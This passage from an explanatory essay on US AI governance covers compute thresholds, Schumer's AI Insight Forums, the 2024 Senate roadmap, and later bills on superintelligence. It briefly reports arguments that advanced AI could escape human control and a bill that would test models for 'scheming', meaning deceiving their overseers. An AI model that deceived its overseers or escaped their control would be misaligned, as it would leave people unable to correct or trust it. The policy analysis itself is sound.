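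OpenAI did not publish how much computation it used to train GPT-4. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, estimated roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the order's threshold was about five times higher. In July 2024, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) reported that no deployed model yet met the threshold. The reporting rules, like most of the July promises, were aimed at the next generation of models.

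Altman had suggested a similar approach in May, when Senator Ossoff asked him how a law should define what it regulated. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee record, Altman said that the "easiest" way was to set a compute threshold. He warned that it would have to change, and might have to come down "as we discover more efficient algorithms". He preferred to list dangerous capabilities, which he thought would be harder but more accurate. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, he named manipulating people's behaviour or beliefs and helping to create new biological agents.

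The order combined the two methods, with a definition based on capabilities and a trigger based on compute. Its examples of dangerous capabilities include biological weapons but not manipulation.

### Whether compute was a good measure

Hooker thought the thresholds were shortsighted and likely to fail. She wrote that no government had justified its choice of number, whether the American 10²⁶ or the 10²⁵ in the European Union's AI Act. Better data and training methods were also letting small models overtake large ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed the older BLOOM, with 176 billion. This shows how fast methods were improving, although it compares the models' size rather than their training compute, which also depends on the amount of training data. She also pointed out that giving a trained model more computing time for each answer can make it more capable.

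Hooker proposed keeping a threshold but having it adjust automatically to the models released each year, and using it together with an index of several measures of risk.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defended training compute as the best available way to decide which models deserve a closer look. Compute tends to rise with capability and risk, developers can calculate it, and outsiders can verify it. It is also available early, whereas testing for dangerous capabilities requires a model. But they called compute thresholds "one tool among many" and thought regulators should also use capability tests.

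Both sides wanted regulators to look at more than compute, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. The kind of error a threshold makes matters more, because the government may never learn about a dangerous model that the threshold misses, while reporting a harmless model is only a modest burden on its developer under a rule like Biden's.

Evidence of that second kind of failure came on 4 December 2026, when Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. If Biden's order had still been in force with its original threshold, its reporting rules would not have covered most of the company's 2026 models, though the largest may still have exceeded the threshold.

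This supports both Hooker's argument against a fixed number and Altman's remark about efficient algorithms. It weakens the case for compute as a first filter less, because Commerce could have lowered the threshold. But to do that well, officials would have needed to know how much compute the leading labs were using. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Outsiders may be able to verify compute in principle, but in this case they were wrong until the company told them.

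Lowering the compute threshold would not solve everything either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how developers can get similar abilities with much less compute through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute.

Kaplan was discussing another possible measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed that labs use it to set limits for themselves. Its advantage over counting operations is that it reflects better algorithms as well as more computing. But it does not cover the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so a limit based on loss alone could miss a large gain in ability.

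### What replaced the order

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It had lasted less than fifteen months, and Congress had not put the order's reporting duties into law. He did not undo the voluntary commitments, which Blumenthal had called unenforceable.

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations remains in use in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier-model laws, covering transparency, safety plans and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

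Anthropic now considers 10²⁶ too high. McCandlish said the company had called that threshold a starting point when it backed SB 53, and had recommended 10²⁵ for large developers since June 2026. He expected the lower threshold to cover more of Anthropic's models than of most rivals', because he believed Anthropic trained more efficiently.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, objected that the lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations would burden smaller developers and help the best-funded labs (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). He put leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed limit. His worry about small companies is reasonable if the threshold applies to everyone, but much weaker if it applies only to large developers, as Anthropic proposes. The lower threshold would also mean more models to oversee. *Trends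 in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 165 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, compared with 81 above 10²⁶.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It directed agencies to develop classified tests of how well a model could carry out cyberattacks, and gave the National Security Agency the final say on which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) says that an earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, and that Trump withdrew it over concerns about competition with China.

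This was closer to the capability threshold that Altman had told Ossoff he preferred, but Altman had wanted the threshold to determine who needed a licence. The new order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, and companies may decline to take part. It is also narrower than Biden's order, since the tests cover cyberattacks but not biological weapons or evasion of human control. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers stay out or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It also notes that the administration had not relied only on voluntary cooperation, since it had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

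## Schumer's AI Insight Forums and what Congress did next

Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who led the Senate in 2023, thought ordinary hearings were too slow for AI. At a hearing, each senator gets about five minutes, and they often ask about unrelated things. In a speech on 21 June, *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, he warned about that pace: "By the time we act, AI will have evolved into something new." Congress also had little earlier AI legislation to build on. He wanted experts with opposing views to argue in one room and do "years of work in a matter of months". The committees would then write the laws.

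The framework's name stood for security, accountability, foundations (meaning democracy and civil rights) and explainability, but Schumer called innovation its "north star". He did not mention AGI. The closest he came was to list the risk of being unable to manage the technology at all, after lost jobs, misinformation and new weapons. He proposed ten topics for his AI Insight Forums, including "guarding against doomsday scenarios".

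Schumer ran the forums with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. The four senators moderated debates among invited guests and kept out the press and the public. The guest numbers below come from *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023), the fullest public account of the series.

| Date (2023) | Subject | Guests |
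|---|---|---|
| 13 September | Inaugural forum | 22 |
| 24 October | Innovation | 21 |
| 1 November | Workforce | 15 |
| 1 November | High-impact uses, such as finance and health | 16 |
| 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18 |
| 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 |
| 29 November | Transparency, explainability and copyright | 19 |
| 6 December | Risk, alignment and "doomsday scenarios" | 17 |
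| 6 December | National security | 21 |

Only the eighth forum dealt mainly with long-term risk. It lasted two hours and had 17 of the 165 guests, about a tenth.

### The first two forums

More than 60 senators came to the first forum to hear Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and other executives, along with union and civil rights leaders. Schumer asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and by his account everyone raised a hand. But the guests disagreed about whether to create a new agency or rely on existing ones.

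In remarks to reporters outside, which his office published as *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*, Schumer twice mentioned doomsday scenarios that guests had raised. Both times he put them last in a list that began with bias, and he did not say what they were. He also argued that government had to set rules because some "rogue companies" would ignore voluntary promises and drag the others down.

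Max Tegmark, whose institute had organised the pause letter, attended the second forum and complained of a "great unwillingness" to discuss existential risks or "to discuss AGI at all", according to FedScoop's *Sen. Chuck Schumer’s second AI Insight Forum covers increased R&D funding* (2023). He said he was the only guest who had really raised the subject, and that another guest had explicitly said they should not talk about it. Tegmark thought AGI could "transform everything in two or three years".

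The subject that day was innovation, and the guests included several prominent investors, so the guests' silence about AGI is weak evidence of what senators believed. One of the investors, Marc Andreessen, had published a manifesto a week earlier that, as Miller put it, appeared to equate AI regulation with murder.

### The eighth forum

Schumer opened the eighth forum by recalling the pause letter. Like Hawley in May, he described it as a call to pause AI development in general. He said the goal was "not to cause panic" but to consider what guardrails, "if any", would prevent long-term harm. He then listed issues for discussion, including the push to build "Artificial General Intelligence, or super-intelligent AI", which people might see as a "digital god" (Schumer, 2023, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*).

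That phrase equates AGI with superintelligence, although OpenAI's leaders had distinguished them in May. But Schumer also asked whether other countries would follow if the United States adopted guardrails "to prevent or slow AGI development", a practical question that any policy on AGI would face.

The guests included Bengio, Russell, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Aleksander Mądry, OpenAI's head of preparedness. They also included the AI researcher and investor Andrew Ng; Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz; a biosecurity specialist; a union official; and the head of the robot maker Boston Dynamics. Only two senators besides the four hosts attended any of the forum, Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin and Alex Padilla of California.

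Schumer first asked each guest to give, in thirty seconds or less, a "p(doom)" and a "p(hope)" for AGI. P(doom) is AI researchers' slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave a figure in double digits. He told Miller that the exact number mattered little to him, because the odds of a coin flip (50%), two heads in a row (25%) or Russian roulette (about 17%) would all be unacceptable. Russell rejected the question, arguing that the outcome depends on what people decide to do and shouldn't be forecast like the weather.

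Several guests put the probability at zero. Russell said these were almost exactly the guests with a financial interest in AI. The senators published no transcript, so nobody outside the room can check this. Financial interest is a reason to be wary of an answer of zero, but MIRI, which exists to study the danger, also has an interest in people taking it seriously. The arguments that guests had set out in written statements are a better guide than the numbers.

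### Bourgon and Omaar

In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023), Bourgon argued that developers would probably soon build AI that surpasses people at most cognitive tasks. He admitted that timing was hard to predict, but said a growing number of researchers thought human-level AI was increasingly likely within ten years and possible within a few. He expected AI to go on to surpass the best humans at scientific research, persuasion and strategies for gaining power, just as machines quickly and permanently overtook the best chess players once programmers had automated the game.

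Bourgon then argued that people would lose control of such systems. Developers "grow" a modern AI model by training it rather than designing it piece by piece, and end up with trillions of numbers that nobody can interpret. Without understanding how a model works, they can't reliably give it the goals they intend. Bourgon compared this with humanity's effect on other species, many of which people have wiped out, not from hostility but because human goals conflicted with their survival. He did not think the AI of 2023 posed an existential threat, but he wrote that if someone built smarter-than-human AI before solving this problem, the most likely outcome was human extinction.

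Chess is good evidence that AI can exceed human ability. It is weaker evidence about how quickly AI will improve, since a program can play millions of games against itself but a scientist often has to wait for an experiment. The comparison with other species shows how AI could cause human extinction without malice, but not that this is the most likely outcome. Bourgon based the claim that extinction was the most likely outcome largely on MIRI's judgement that researchers were nowhere near a solution.

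For these reasons, he wanted a federal office that could license frontier AI. In the meantime, companies would have to test for dangerous capabilities and report to the government's new AI Safety Institute, which could stop development in a national security emergency. He also wanted a registry of advanced chips and an international coalition whose members would not build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed it was safe. The coalition would confine the most powerful hardware to a limited number of monitored sites, with no exceptions for governments or armies.

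Hodan Omaar, a policy analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, thought lawmakers were hearing a story more than an argument. In her *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), she objected to the phrase "God-like AI", which the investor Ian Hogarth had popularised that April. She compared the alarm with earlier fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Some physicists had taken the possibility seriously enough to write papers about it. That did not happen, and she argued that halting the research would have been a mistake.

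The comparison is not very reassuring about AI. Physicists had well-tested theories to apply, and evidence that cosmic rays had been producing more energetic collisions in the atmosphere for billions of years without harm. AI researchers had no comparable theories or evidence. Several companies were also deliberately trying to build AGI, whereas nobody built the collider to make a dangerous black hole.

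Because experts disagreed about the risk and policymakers could not tell who was right, Omaar proposed an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It would agree on a definition of AGI, develop tests for it, watch for its arrival, and plan whom to notify and how to respond. Companies could take part voluntarily, and whistleblowers could report to it. She preferred this to a scientific panel like the one on climate change because AI safety research was so new that any consensus might be fragile.

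The two disagreed mainly about when to act. Bourgon wanted governments to stop smarter-than-human AI before anyone could build it, while Omaar wanted them to be able to recognise AGI. If loss of control would follow soon after such systems became possible, as Bourgon argued, Omaar's institute might warn governments too late. But Bourgon's coalition would also have needed a way to identify which systems to stop, and Omaar's institute could have supplied one.

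Other statements were blunter. Ng wrote of "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe" in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*. Casado (2023), in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, named "AI doomerism" as the threat and said its proponents offered little or no data. According to another guest, Okezue Bell of the technology group Fidutam, the guests mainly disagreed about whether AGI should be the principal worry. Many guests thought AGI could be built soon.

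Afterwards, Schumer told reporters that the panel had been calmer than the many experts who had publicly warned of threats to civilisation, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*. Young said there were many gradations between "doomsday level" and "not doomsday level", and he hoped for a way to measure them. Schumer wanted committees to start writing legislation in early 2024.

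### Secrecy and industry influence

Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, attended the first forum and called closed sessions for tech giants a "terrible precedent" for making law. Senators could not ask questions at that session, and about 60% of the guests came from well-known technology companies. Later guest lists were more mixed. Miller counted 108 guests by the sixth forum, of whom 44 came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from universities. The national security forum was less mixed. Most of its 21 guests came from technology, defence or related policy work, and only three represented civil liberties groups or unions.

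Schumer defended the forums' privacy by arguing that it made people candid. He said the guests at the first forum had talked to each other "unvarnished". Mike Capps of the AI company Howso, a later guest, agreed. *2023’s most pleasant surprise* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that Capps found the senators well informed and was glad that nobody was performing for television, as senators often do at public hearings.

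Holding the forums in private probably encouraged candour, but it left no public record of what guests said when challenged or what senators asked about AGI. The public can read many of the guests' written statements.

### The roadmap of May 2024

The four senators published their conclusions on 15 May 2024, in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* (2024). It is a list of suggestions for committees, not a bill. In the section on national security, the senators note the uncertainty about whether general-purpose AI will achieve AGI and the lack of agreement on what AGI is. They encourage committees to "better define AGI in consultation with experts", to "characterize both the likelihood of AGI development and the magnitude of the risks", and to develop a policy framework "based on that analysis".

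The senators took AGI seriously enough to ask for a policy, but they wanted AGI defined and its risks assessed first. They did not name a committee or set a deadline. Their request for a definition resembles Omaar's proposal, but they did not name an institute to do the work or mention Bourgon's global coalition.

Biden's executive order had shown that committees did not need to wait for a definition of AGI. In a separate section on AI risks, the senators ask committees to consider rules based on capabilities and to work out when to require testing before a model's release. They also urge companies not to release systems that don't meet industry standards, but propose no penalty.

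The senators were much more definite about money. They wanted at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI innovation "as soon as possible", and asked for emergency legislation to close the gap between current spending and that amount. The figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Schumer said one person had mentioned it at the first forum, and in October he told reporters that participants in the second had agreed on it. Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's former executive director, was a guest at both. Some of the money would have gone to the AI Safety Institute and to research on trustworthy AI, rather than to making AI more powerful.

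The privacy association IAPP found "minimal calls for explicit guardrails" in the roadmap. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collected reactions that were mostly disappointed or condemning, although IBM's chief executive praised the roadmap.

One of the narrower ideas that the senators wanted committees to consider became law in the TAKE IT DOWN Act. But in September 2026 the Associated Press reported in *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (Fortune, 2026) that Congress had still "done little to rein in the AI industry".

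### From AGI to superintelligence

Some lawmakers wrote much more directly about advanced AI in their later bills. Hawley and Blumenthal, whose 2023 framework had not mentioned AGI, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. It has a legal definition of "artificial superintelligence" with three parts, all of which a system must meet or be easy to modify to meet:

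- working autonomously for long stretches in pursuit of broad objectives
- matching or exceeding human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks
- potentially being able to modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control

The second part is close to the usual definition of AGI, so the senators were using "superintelligence" to mean AGI that is also autonomous and might rewrite itself. Their definition was less demanding than the one OpenAI's leaders had used.

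The bill would require developers of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Testers would look for loss of control and "scheming", meaning attempts by a model to deceive the people in charge of it. A developer that refused could not deploy the model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to suggest ways, including "potential nationalization", to prevent or manage superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise.

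The bill is still weaker than the 2023 licensing scheme in one important respect, because it requires companies to submit their models for testing but does not require the models to pass. Its compute threshold is also harder to change than the one in Biden's order, because any new definition would need a joint resolution of Congress. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), published by Bourgon's institute, MIRI, nevertheless calls the bill an "exciting step." The Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and as of June 2026 LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, listed no further action.

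Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas went further on 3 September 2026, when they announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

In their own summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar include systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, whereas news reports described the ban as covering AI that exceeds human cognition. The summary also includes systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Either condition is enough, unlike in the Hawley-Blumenthal definition. With this wording, the bill would ban AGI as most people define it, and if Brockman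 was right about Astra, it might ban a product already on sale.

The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and get approval before release. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Casar said the pause would not cover all AI systems. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors while calling for "a more measured approach".

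President Trump wanted America to build superintelligence first. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that he told the United Nations General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Sanders and Casar published their bill the next day, 23 September. The Associated Press gave it "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules, and it has not become law.
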